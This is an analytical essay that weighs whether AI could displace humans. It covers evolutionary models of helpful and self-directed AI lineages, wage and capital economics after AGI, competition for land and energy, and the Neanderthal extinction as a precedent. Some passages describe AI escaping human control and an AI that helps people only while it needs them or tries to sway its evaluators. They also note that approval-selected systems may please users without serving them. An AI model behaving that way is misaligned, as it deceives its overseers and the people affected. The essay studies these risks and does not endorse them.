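Even if competition favours some helpful behaviour, it may not favour enough to keep the human population growing. Let b be the amount by which helpful AI activity raises human population growth, and d the amount by which the same quantity of self-directed activity lowers it. When AI has a very large influence on people's lives, the population grows only if the share of helpful behaviour is above about d/(b + d). If b and d are equal, that threshold is about 50 per cent. The 30 per cent in the illustration would be enough only if b were more than about 2.3 times d.

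If people get less than the share they need, the outcome depends on whether AI can do without them. In the illustration, self-repair saves a tenth of the systems, so a completely self-directed lineage could grow at 0.394 per period even with nobody left to restore it. If people need 50 per cent and get 30, the AI population keeps growing and people eventually die out.

Suppose instead that the systems can't repair themselves, and that the same tenth survives because people restore some self-directed systems by mistake. Every number in the table stays the same, including the best share of 30 per cent. But as the human population shrinks, people can restore fewer systems, so each shock cuts the AI population more deeply. AI then has less influence, and people can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that in this case the human population can't dwindle to zero, provided there is a limit to how much AI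 can affect human growth.

So Butler was partly right. In this model, AI's complete dependence on people protects them from extinction, even if the AI does too little for them. But the protection may be weak. In one simulation, the human population falls and recovers as the AI population collapses and grows back. The model also treats population as a continuous quantity, so the proof doesn't rule out a fall to numbers so low that a real population would die out.

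If AI can sustain its own growth while human help still matters, the result may depend on chance. A growing human population can restore more systems, which makes helpful behaviour more valuable to AI lineages and so helps the population grow further. This loop can also work in reverse. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 sequences of shocks from identical starting conditions. Within ten human generations, 52 per cent of the runs had reached the point where helpful behaviour was sufficient. In one of the two runs they show in detail, five shocks struck during the first human generation, and the outcome was good for people. In the other, only one shock struck in that period, so the AI population grew faster and people began to decline before AI had become helpful enough.

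To see how demanding the required share is, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, with no self-repair and no rewards in normal times. Competition favoured enough helpful behaviour in 2.4 per cent of them. Making one of the four main assumptions more favourable, such as more frequent shocks or more accurate targeting, raised this to between 5.5 and 20.1 per cent, and making all four more favourable raised it to 99.7 per cent. With the original ranges and a reward of 20 per cent in normal times, the figure was 36.4 per cent. As Lo and Zhao stress, none of these figures is a probability that humanity will survive, because nobody knows which values are realistic. But the results suggest that people shouldn't rely only on restoration after failures to make AI helpful.

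### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

Dependence would be most secure if AI systems could reproduce only together with people. In 2025, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this with the fusion of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells and calls the idea speculative.

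In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) imagines parents' AI devices passing their algorithms on to their children's devices. Systems that helped families have and raise children would then spread with those families, while systems that harmed families would die out with them. Nobody would need to evaluate the systems or decide which to reward, because AI and people would succeed or fail together.

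This would work only if the algorithms spread mainly through families. If an algorithm could also pass from one family to another, or if a company could sell it to millions of users in a day, a version that was good at spreading could outcompete one that was good for its family. AI systems already spread in that way. Selection through families would also be very slow, since dozens of AI generations fit into one human generation. And it would reward AI for increasing the number of descendants, which is different from making people happy or leaving them in charge of their lives.

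### What evidence would help

People still decide which AI systems to train, fund and run, which is close to a breeder scenario. Good behaviour by current systems is therefore weak evidence about what would happen without human control, and it could last long after that control ended. Lo and Zhao simulated three populations of AI that people had first selected for helpfulness and then stopped controlling. The average share of helpful behaviour stayed at 87 per cent or more during the first human generation after control ended. It was falling towards a final value of between 20 and 48 per cent, and typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close. Helpfulness can disappear much faster where people restore systems without regard to their behaviour. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, the ratio of entirely helpful systems to self-directed ones falls to about 8 per cent of its former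 value within one human generation.

These times come from a model in which AI systems don't reason about their situation. A system that did might help people only while it needed them, or try to influence the people who evaluate it. Lo and Zhao acknowledge this limitation. They also represent the effects of AI on people with just one number for benefit and one for harm, and usually assume that AI lineages adjust to new conditions immediately.

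Evidence about what people reward would be more useful than evidence about how current systems behave. For example, it would help to know whether companies retire a profitable AI system when they find out that it harms people who aren't their customers, and whether firms lose business if their systems refuse to mislead anyone. One discouraging sign is that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with Claude that had the potential to harm them. If developers select for approval, they may get systems that please users but aren't good for them.

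It would also help to know how often a single fault disables a whole family of models. Lo and Zhao assume a 0.1 to 5 per cent chance per AI generation, but say they have no record of such events on which to base an estimate. AI's dependence on people is easier to observe. Engineers could measure how long a data centre, and the power stations and chip factories that supply it, would keep working if no people came to work, and whether that time is getting longer.

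Regulators could also track how close AI has come to an ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to apply without measurable thresholds. They propose that regulators assess the software around a model as well as the model itself, to find out whether the whole system can evolve. At the appliance maker, an inspector would ask whether the advertising system can start new copies, whether those copies keep the changes it has made to itself, and whether anyone at the firm has to approve them.

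## Checking whether a smaller share means a worse life

The fifth premise is that people whose share shrinks will eventually lose their livelihoods or their lives. An obvious objection comes from the economic theory of trade, which shows that people can gain from trading with someone who does everything better than they do.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Suppose that in an hour the appliance maker's AI system can write 10 advertisements or answer 20 customer letters, while a copywriter can write 1 advertisement or answer 5 letters. If each spends four hours on each job, together they write 44 advertisements and answer 100 letters. If the copywriter instead spends all eight hours on letters, while the AI spends five hours on advertisements and three on letters, they still answer 100 letters but write 50 advertisements.

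The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up half an advertisement for each letter it answers, while the copywriter gives up only a fifth of one. Economists say the copywriter has a *comparative advantage* in letters. This would still be true if the AI became a thousand times faster at both jobs.

The copywriter's wage is another matter. The AI can answer five letters in 15 minutes, so if it costs $2 an hour to run, an hour of the copywriter's work saves the firm 50 cents. No employer who cares only about cost will pay more than that. An eight-hour day then earns $4, which won't cover food and rent, although both sides are still better off than if they didn't trade. If the AI became a thousand times faster at the same running cost, the copywriter's hour would be worth a twentieth of a cent. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, makes the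 same point: comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food. (*AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work.)

Barnett also explains why wages could stay below subsistence. When all workers are human, wages that low eventually rise again, because people starve and labour becomes scarce. With AI workers, the labour supply no longer shrinks when people can't live on their pay, so wages can fall to the cost of powering and maintaining an AI. A falling share could reduce the human population in this way, but this argument applies only to people who have nothing to live on except their wages.

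### When scarce computing power keeps wages up

Let α be the computing time that it takes to do an hour of a person's work, and p the price of an hour of computing. The most that an employer will pay for the person's hour is then

w = pα.

In the example, α is a quarter of an hour and p is $2. People who expect wages to hold up reply that p could be far higher, because computing power has better uses than answering letters. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the idea behind this reply, that even a vastly superior AI has opportunity costs and so could gain from leaving some work to people. If a chip could earn $200 an hour designing medicines, nobody would rent it out for $2 to answer letters, and an employer would pay up to $50 for the copywriter's hour.

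The reply fails if p or α falls far enough. If a chip earns $200 an hour and costs $2 an hour to provide, investors will build more chips, and the extra ones will go to less valuable uses until the price approaches $2. Better software can lower wages just as much by reducing α, with no new chips. If the AI learns to answer five letters in nine seconds, a price of $200 an hour again gives a wage of 50 cents. Even in the job where replacing them takes the most computing, people can live on their wages only while pα exceeds their living costs.

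A chip shortage therefore protects wages less than it might seem to. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that scarcity will raise the price of access to the best models, but that smaller, cheaper models will quickly match today's best ones. Another estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they all used the most capable models, or billions if they used efficient open ones. So whether computing is scarce depends partly on how capable a model the job requires.

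Fifty cents an hour is an illustration, and present costs are mostly higher. *On economics of A S I agents* assumes that each step an agent takes costs between $0.02 and $0.55, and that an hour of human work takes 50 to 120 steps, so the agent would cost between $1 and $66 to do that work. According to *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Anthropic spent about $22 in one experiment for each hour that an automated AI researcher ran. If that figure fell 13-fold a year, as the cost of benchmark answers has, it would reach 50 cents in about a year and a half. If it fell by 40 per cent a year, like Zhu's token prices, it would take more than seven years. Neither calculation shows when an hour of an agent's work will be as useful as an hour of a person's.

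### Wages that rise before they collapse

The ceiling on wages doesn't show how wages change before they reach it. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As machines become able to do more of the tasks, the ones that still need people become more valuable, because output depends on getting every task done. This pushes wages up. But people also crowd into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down.

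With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations and the number of workers set at 1, output is

Y = 0.5 / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²].

Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, and K is the amount of capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers. The wage is the extra output from a little more labour. If K stays at its starting value of 4.6, the equation gives the following results:

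| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 1.27 | 1.15 | 91 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 2.10 | 1.41 | 67 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18 per cent |

Between 60 and 80 per cent, output grows by a third while wages fall by more than half. Beyond about 82 per cent, there aren't enough tasks that only people can do to keep everyone employed. Some people then do the same tasks as machines and earn what a machine earns, so the last row doesn't follow the equation above.

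In practice, capital would also grow, which raises wages. If K had reached 20 by the time machines could do 80 per cent of tasks, the wage would be 3.86 instead of 0.62. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment. But once machines can do every task, the wage is 0.50 no matter how much capital there is.

The paper simulates four versions of the race between automation and investment. If automation continues at its traditional pace, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages grow almost as fast. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth simulation, wages collapse after a burst of automation, but some hard tasks remain unautomated, and wages recover from about the ninth year, once investment has caught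 up. Neither early growth nor an early collapse would therefore prove what will happen to wages in the long run.

The simulations don't establish absolute displacement, because the model has no subsistence level. The wage falls by about 64 per cent, from 1.40 to 0.50, and whether anyone could live on that depends on how rich workers were to begin with. The size of the fall depends on the assumption that a unit of capital and a unit of labour do the same amount of an automated task. Wages might not collapse if people chose to keep some jobs for themselves. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests and judges as examples.

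### A guarantee for workers, and its exceptions

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more reassuring about wages, although he makes the extreme assumptions that AI can eventually do all valuable work and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, such as live performance, which doesn't. If only people did a bottleneck task, their limited numbers would hold back economic growth, so it would be worthwhile to use AI for that task too. AI therefore ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

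In Restrepo's model, wages have the same ceiling as the copywriter's, which is the value of the computing needed to replace the person in the most demanding task. Wages stop growing while the economy continues to grow, so labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, 8 billion people perform 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second, so once computers can do 10³⁰, wages would be less than 1 per cent of total income.

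Even so, Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. A small group of workers who moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way could earn their old wages there. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them would increase total output. But a competitive market already arranges production so that no such move can increase output, so workers must on average earn at least as much as before.

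The proof assumes that only labour and computing power are scarce. But a zone without AI would also need land, water and fuel, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but thinks the danger is limited because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and the returns on land together would still rise, though a worker who owns no land could still be worse off. His guarantee also covers only total wages. When AI learns the last task that only a particular group of workers could do, their wages can drop suddenly.

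Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian's response to Restrepo, *Discussion* (2025), points out that he compares full automation with an economy that has no automation. Workers have already gained from partial automation, so moving from today's economy to full automation could make them worse off. They also doubt that computing power will grow fast enough for his long-run result to matter soon. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades at tasks computer vision could already do, even if the cost of computer vision halved every year.

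Models from 2026 mostly refine the earlier results. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the wage of workers whom AI can replace equals the price of the AI input throughout the transition, as the copywriter's wage does. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows why relative and absolute losses need separate tests. In its model, the effect of automation depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, or how easily firms can swap one input for another. Automation lowers labour's share of income when the elasticity is above 1, but it lowers wages only when the elasticity is above about 3. Between those values, workers become richer while their share shrinks.

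Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* suggests how large the short-run effects might be. In its most extreme scenario, the economy is 32 per cent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, but still far above 50 cents an hour, and wages in other occupations are higher.

Longer-run wage forecasts differ widely even among people familiar with the same models, so modelling has done little to settle the question. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within a century. Benzell and Fradkin report that, after reading Restrepo, Benzell raised his estimate of the chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI from 70 to 71 per cent, while Fradkin remained agnostic.

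### What happened to horses

Horses are the usual historical example of workers whose wages fell below subsistence. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, decades after railways had taken over long-distance transport. Railways still needed horses to carry goods to and from the stations. Then engines became small enough for carts and ploughs, and by 1924 fewer than 2 million working horses remained. Clark notes that the displaced horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed.

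Horses are therefore a real example of both the limit on comparative advantage and the pattern in Korinek and Suh's model, in which demand rises for a long time before it collapses. They also weaken the argument that new technology has always created work for people. It did so while people were the bottleneck, but no economic law requires it to, according to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by Korinek.

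A common reply is that people, unlike horses, can learn new jobs. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs combine old abilities. Writing instructions for AI systems is a recent occupation, but people were already deciding what they wanted, writing it down, and reading and judging the result. An AI that could do all of these could do the job too. The reply is still strong as long as AI lacks some of the abilities that new jobs need.

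The more important difference is that horses owned nothing. Their owners decided how many to feed and breed, and when a horse cost more than it earned, they sold it for slaughter or didn't replace it. People decide whether to have children, and they can vote. Many also own houses, land or shares in the companies that would replace them. The fate of the horse shows what can happen to a population that has only its labour, so it supports the fifth premise only if people lose their property and political rights or never had enough of them.

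### Living on capital instead of wages

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, but most people to become much better off because they also have income from investments. They write on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their reasoning is sound for people with enough investments. If the appliance maker's profits triple after it dismisses its copywriters, a copywriter who owns a large enough share of the firm gains more than she loses in wages.

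Most copywriters own very little capital. At a 5 per cent return, savings of $20,000 bring in $1,000 a year, while savings of $2 million bring in $100,000. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people who enter the transition with little savings might be unable to support themselves afterwards.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that the gap between owners would also keep widening. Until now, they think, capital and labour have mostly been complements, so when the rich built more factories, labour became relatively scarce and wages rose, which limited owners' share of total income. They expect this limit to disappear once AI can replace workers. Fortunes would then grow at whatever rate their owners could earn and reinvest. The share equation also applies here. If one family's fortune grows at 8 per cent a year and another's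 at 5 per cent, the ratio between them grows about seventeenfold in a century.

This is relative displacement among people, and the slower family still gets richer. But the same arithmetic would apply between people and AI systems that owned property, because people spend much of their income on living and an AI system might reinvest nearly all of its income. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, lists assumptions that they leave unstated. These include that people remain the main owners of capital, that people can still invest sensibly when AI outthinks them, and that everyone respects property claims indefinitely and at any scale.

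The last assumption has attracted the most criticism. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), Beren Millidge accepts that humanity could become a class of *rentiers*, people who live off what they own while contributing little or nothing, but he rejects the idea that ownership alone will secure this. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have often seized property and revoked rights, even when they depended on people. A state that ran on AI would have less reason to hold back. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* likewise predicts that the powerful will have less incentive to care about people once nobody needs human labour.

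These arguments show that people would lose one source of protection, but not that anyone would want to take their property. A government that doesn't need its pensioners may still leave their shares alone, especially since the law that protects those shares also protects the assets of banks, AI companies and the very rich. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* predicts less redistribution once states have less need to serve their citizens, but suggests that established democracies might keep serving them for a while. However, laws can protect some owners and not others, and the temptation to make exceptions grows with the value of what people own. Property could plausibly protect people for decades, which is longer than most forecasts about AI cover. But the fifth premise is about what happens "in the end", and nobody has shown that property rights would last indefinitely between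 parties with very unequal power. The Neanderthals didn't have even this protection, because they shared no property law with *Homo sapiens*.

### Redistribution and rights for AI

People without capital would need somebody to give them some. Funding this looks less difficult than getting political agreement to it. World output is very roughly $100 trillion a year. If AI raised it tenfold, 1 per cent of it, shared equally among 8 billion people, would give each person about $1,250 a year. If output rose a hundredfold, the same 1 per cent would give each person $12,500. These figures assume that necessities cost what they do now.

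Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine how governments could raise the money once wages no longer provide it. They treat taxing autonomous AI systems as a harvesting problem, like managing a fishery. Taking a lot now leaves less to grow and therefore less to take later, so the best tax rate depends on how much people value the future compared with the present. They also assess taxes on robots, computing power and tokens, as well as sovereign wealth funds, which invest for a whole population, and windfall clauses, under which companies promise to share any exceptionally large profits. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out its returns.

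If a government gives every citizen shares in a fund before the transition, they are harder to take away than a yearly payment. The government can stop the payment by leaving it out of the next budget, but it would have to confiscate the shares. Neither protects people from a state that is willing to do both. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about shifting the burden from the economy to the state applies to all these proposals, since each makes people depend on governments instead of employers.

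In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Their main concern is conflict. An AI system has little to lose from fighting people if anyone can confiscate its earnings, but it gains from peace if it can trade with them. With these rights, AI systems would also have a stake in the law that protects people's property.

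Salib and Goldstein's proposal relies on gains from trade, so the limit on comparative advantage applies to it too. If an hour of human work is worth 50 cents to an AI system, the system loses little when trade stops. Letting AI systems own property would also let them save, invest and bid against people for land. The proposal could therefore make violent displacement less likely but peaceful displacement more likely.

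### Competition for land, energy and materials

Restrepo's guarantee is weakest when resources are scarce, and scarcity also hurts wages in Korinek and Suh's model. If 10 per cent of income goes to the owners of resources that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even when automation continues at its traditional pace. After 25 years, workers are no longer scarcer than machines. In ecological terms, the niches of people and AI overlap where both need these resources, since people need land to grow food and cheap software can't replace it.

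Epoch AI's essay on wages contains a simple equation for the effect:

Y = A LᵃKᵇWᶜ,

where a + b + c = 1. L is all labour, human and AI, K is capital, W is land and A is the level of technology. Suppose c is 0.1, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same amount of land. Wages fall by half unless technology improves. That sounds manageable, since a doubling of A would restore them. But the rent for a piece of land rises about 500-fold before any improvement in technology, so the amount of land that a day's wages can rent falls to a thousandth of what it was. Better technology doesn't change this ratio, because it raises wages and rents equally. It helps only if people learn to live on less land, for example by growing more food on each hectare.

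The figure of a thousandth depends on the form of the equation, which fixes land's share of income at 10 per cent forever. If AI needed very little land, land's share would fall and rents would rise less. The equation still shows how absolute displacement could happen in a booming economy with stable wages. An official price index might not reveal it either. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that in such an extreme case entertainment and other products of cheap cognition might still be abundant, so the average price of what people buy could fall while housing and food became unaffordable.

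So far, AI's demand for electricity is easier to measure than its demand for other resources. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours, or just under 3 per cent, by 2030. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and process payments. If data centres' electricity use kept outgrowing other uses at the projected rate, their share would reach one half around 2060. The difference in growth rates may not stay constant, so this is not a forecast.

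Electricity differs from land because people can build more power stations. If supply grows as fast as data centres' demand, households can use as much as before even as their share shrinks. If supply lags, data centres can outbid them. Suppose a chip draws one kilowatt and earns $2 an hour. Its owner has already paid for it, so he would pay up to $2 for a kilowatt-hour rather than switch it off. A household that normally pays 20 cents can't match that for heating. Governments can shield households with separate tariffs or by making data centres bring their own supply, and voters have a strong reason to demand this. The rest of the fifth premise also depends on whether voters could still do so after a long period of disempowerment.

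AI's use of other materials is growing quickly. Spending on data centres, computing hardware and networks rose to 1.4 per cent of American output in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier level, according to Epoch AI. That spending pays for steel, copper and builders that could otherwise have gone into housing, but it is a small enough share of output that most of them remain in their existing uses.

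### What labour markets show so far

The evidence of harm to workers is clearest for the young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, of Stanford University, used payroll records to compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as software development, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. In an update from August 2026, the gap was 19 per cent. The change appeared mainly in the number of jobs, not in pay.

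The comparison is meant to rule out causes that affect all young workers, such as a weak economy, and the 2025 study also allowed for shocks to individual firms. But the comparison can't rule out other causes that mainly affected exposed occupations. For example, technology companies hired unusually many people during the pandemic, and rising interest rates then hurt them more than most companies. The update's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so the researchers don't claim that AI has reduced employment in general.

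In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. The data ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before capable agents were common. They also cover people who already had jobs, so they might not capture the effect of firms keeping their staff but no longer hiring graduates. This makes the Danish results easier to reconcile with the American ones.

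Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed Americans in August 2026, and one in five said that AI now does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor. We can't tell from their answers how much work this was, or whether the people who used to do it found something else to do.

Labour's share of total income is an even cruder measure. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as remarkably stable, at around 60 per cent for over a century, while *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* refers to research from 2014 and 2018 that found a long decline in several economies. Today's AI didn't cause that decline, because the research predates it. Economists also measure the share in different ways, such as how they divide the income of the self-employed between work and capital. A fall of a percentage point or two in the next few years would be hard to attribute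 to AI.

None of these studies tests the fifth premise directly, because employment figures don't show how people live after they lose a job or fail to get one. Researchers would have to follow the young people missing from the Stanford study's payroll data to find out. If they earn as much in other occupations, they have lost little. If their parents or the state support them, their living standards depend on how long that support continues. If they have become poorer, that would be absolute displacement on a small scale, in an economy that still needs most people's work.

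## Establishing whether competition removed the Neanderthals

The Neanderthals are a precedent for competitive displacement only if they died out because *Homo sapiens* had a lasting advantage over them. Archaeologists agree fairly well on when and where the two populations lived, but much less on why the Neanderthals disappeared.

### Who lived where, and when

Neanderthals evolved in Eurasia about 400,000 years ago and lived from Spain to Siberia. Estimates of their population at any one time range from roughly 5,000 to 70,000. Their groups had fewer than 20 adults and were often inbred, according to Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?*. *Homo sapiens* appeared in Africa about 300,000 years ago and settled in Europe between about 55,000 and 45,000 years ago.

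Radiocarbon dates from 40 sites between Spain and Russia put the end of the Neanderthals in Europe between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. Some archaeologists have argued that Neanderthals survived in Iberia until as late as 30,000 years ago, but contamination probably explains those dates. A bone that is 40,000 years old has lost more than 99 per cent of its radiocarbon, so if 1 per cent of the carbon in a sample is modern, the bone will look about 33,000 years old. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* makes the more modest claim that Neanderthals survived in southern Iberia until about 36,000 years ago.

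The two populations overlapped in Europe for somewhere between 2,600 and 7,000 years, but the local picture varies a lot. Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues (2023), in *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe*, divided the continent into 16 regions and estimated when tools of the Neanderthal kind ended in each and when tools of the *Homo sapiens* kind began. They did this twice, once with a broad set of dates and once with only those from material that people had handled, such as cut bones and charcoal from hearths. Their most likely dates imply these overlaps:

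| Region | Broad set of dates | Stricter set |
|---|---|---|
| Lower Danube | 7,900 years | 6,100 years |
| Rhône basin | 9,500 years | 2,400 years |
| Mediterranean Iberia | 6,000 years | 6,000 years |
| Carpathians | None (gap of 2,400 years) | None (gap of 3,800 years) |
| Britain | None (gap of 1,200 years) | None (gap of 7,200 years) |

The stricter set removes three quarters of the overlap in the Rhône basin, so no single figure for how long the two groups coexisted is reliable. The estimates also depend on matching each style of tool to the right makers, and an overlap within a region doesn't show that the two groups lived in the same valley. They certainly met somewhere, because they interbred. Genetic work published in 2024 dates most of the interbreeding to between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago.

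In four of the 16 regions, Neanderthal tools disappeared before *Homo sapiens* tools appeared. Competition can't have removed the Neanderthals from these regions unless archaeologists have missed the first *Homo sapiens* arrivals or these Neanderthals depended on neighbours who had already lost territory to *Homo sapiens*. Plant growth in the four regions was on average 27 per cent lower than where the two populations overlapped, and it varied more. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues also found that the overlap lasted longer where the land supported more small and medium-sized grazing animals. Competition for food would produce this pattern, but so would hunger that killed off small Neanderthal groups even without competitors.

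### Arrivals that came to nothing

*Homo sapiens* had entered Eurasia long before this, but the Neanderthals outlasted those early arrivals. *Homo sapiens* buried their dead in the Skhul and Qafzeh caves, in what is now Israel, between about 120,000 and 90,000 years ago. Neanderthals were living in the same region tens of thousands of years later. In 2024, geneticists reported traces of *Homo sapiens* DNA in Neanderthals from two periods of interbreeding, one more than 200,000 years ago and one a little over 100,000 years ago.

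Several later arrivals also left no lasting population. At Grotte Mandrin, a cave in southern France, excavators found a child's tooth about 54,000 years old that they attribute to *Homo sapiens*, with Neanderthal remains in the layers above and below it. Genome analysis in 2024 showed that people who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia belonged to a small population with no known living descendants.

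Small numbers could explain these failures even if *Homo sapiens* had always been better at the Neanderthals' way of life. By a standard approximation, a line of descent that grows by 2 per cent per generation has only about a 4 per cent chance of lasting, because most lines die out by chance in their early generations. A group of ten unrelated founders would then have about a one in three chance of leaving any lasting descendants. The early failures are therefore compatible with a small permanent advantage, but they fit equally well with one that appeared only later, such as better tools or larger numbers.

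### Signs of violence

The physical evidence of violence consists mainly of a few injuries. A young Neanderthal man from St. Césaire in France, who lived about 40,000 years ago, had a skull fracture from a sharp implement. An older man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq, who lived about 50,000 years ago, had a partly healed stab wound on a rib. According to Live Science, there is no way to tell whether *Homo sapiens* or other Neanderthals inflicted these wounds. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* describes direct confrontation between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* as unsubstantiated.

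The lack of skeletal evidence for deadly raids is weak evidence of peace. Archaeologists have few Neanderthal skeletons from the period of contact with modern humans, and a few deadly raids in each generation could easily have left nothing for them to find.

### Whether both needed the same things

Competition could have mattered only if Neanderthals and modern humans needed the same scarce resources. Banks and colleagues looked for shared needs with the help of software that biologists use to map where a species could live. They gave it the locations of dated archaeological sites, the shape of the land, and simulated temperature and rainfall for three periods between 43,300 and 36,500 years ago. The software then mapped everywhere in Europe with conditions similar to those at the sites.

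In the first two periods, the areas that suited each population overlapped broadly, though southern Iberia suited only the Neanderthals. In the third, when the climate turned mild, the Neanderthals' range shrank to parts of the Mediterranean while *Homo sapiens* spread over most of central and southern Europe. To test whether climate could explain the retreat, Banks and colleagues looked for where the conditions Neanderthals had lived in during the second period occurred in the third. Because these conditions had become more widespread, Banks and colleagues concluded that *Homo sapiens* was keeping the Neanderthals out of land that still suited them.

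That projection may be correct, but the test of it is very weak, because only five Neanderthal sites in the study date from the mild period. The area that all ten versions of the model classed as suitable covered 46 per cent of the map and contained three of the five sites. Five sites placed at random would do at least as well 43 per cent of the time. Under two looser definitions of "suitable", the area contained four of the five sites, and random placement would do at least as well 28 per cent of the time under one and 42 per cent under the other. Banks and colleagues give lower probabilities, from 6 to 14 per cent, which match the chance of beating the observed score rather than of at least equalling it. Even these are above the 5 per cent threshold that Banks and colleagues say the result meets.

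Bone protein holds evidence about diet. Its proportion of heavy nitrogen rises with each step up the food chain, and the form of its carbon gives clues about which plants and animals were at the start of that chain. Fabre, Condemi and colleagues (2011), in *Neanderthals versus Modern Humans*, compiled such measurements for 599 human and animal specimens and modelled each population's diet as a mixture of three types of food. The same type made up the largest share for both Neanderthals (48 to 67 per cent) and *Homo sapiens* of the same period (58 to 72 per cent). The other two types also ranked in the same order, except in south-western Europe, where the *Homo sapiens* figure comes from a single individual.

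The model assumes that both populations ate the same kinds of food, so it can only detect differences in how much of each they ate. Fabre and colleagues also assumed that the two coexisted for at least 15,000 years, much longer than even the 9,500 years that the broad set of newer dates implies for the Rhône basin. A more basic problem is that two populations that both hunt horse and reindeer compete only when there isn't enough for both. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues' link between grazing animals and coexistence bears more directly on whether prey was scarce.

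### How large an advantage was necessary

Flores, in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, gave Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* the same food supply and birth rate, but gave Neanderthals a slightly higher death rate. The ratio of Neanderthals to *Homo sapiens* then shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between the death rates. Assuming an average lifespan of 30 to 40 years and an extinction that took 5,000 to 10,000 years, Flores calculated that the death rates needed to differ by only 0.3 to 0.8 per cent.

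That figure is too low, because his "extinction time" is only the time the ratio takes to fall to 37 per cent of its starting value. If there were 99 Neanderthals for each *Homo sapiens* at the start, there would still be about 36 for each at the end. For Neanderthals to fall from 99 per cent of the combined population to 1 per cent in the same 5,000 to 10,000 years, the death rates would have to differ by about 3 to 7 per cent.

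Writers on the subject often cite a 1989 model by the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow, in which a 2 per cent difference in mortality wipes out the Neanderthals within about 30 generations, or a thousand years. This description omits the period over which the 2 per cent applies. To go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, *Homo sapiens* would need about 11,500 years with a growth advantage of 2 per cent per generation of 25 years, but only about 460 with one of 2 per cent a year. Over 30 generations, an advantage of 2 per cent per generation multiplies the ratio of *Homo sapiens* to Neanderthals by only 1.8, far too little for replacement. So if the thousand years is right, the 2 per cent would have to apply to intervals shorter than a generation, such as single years or the age groups that demographers use.

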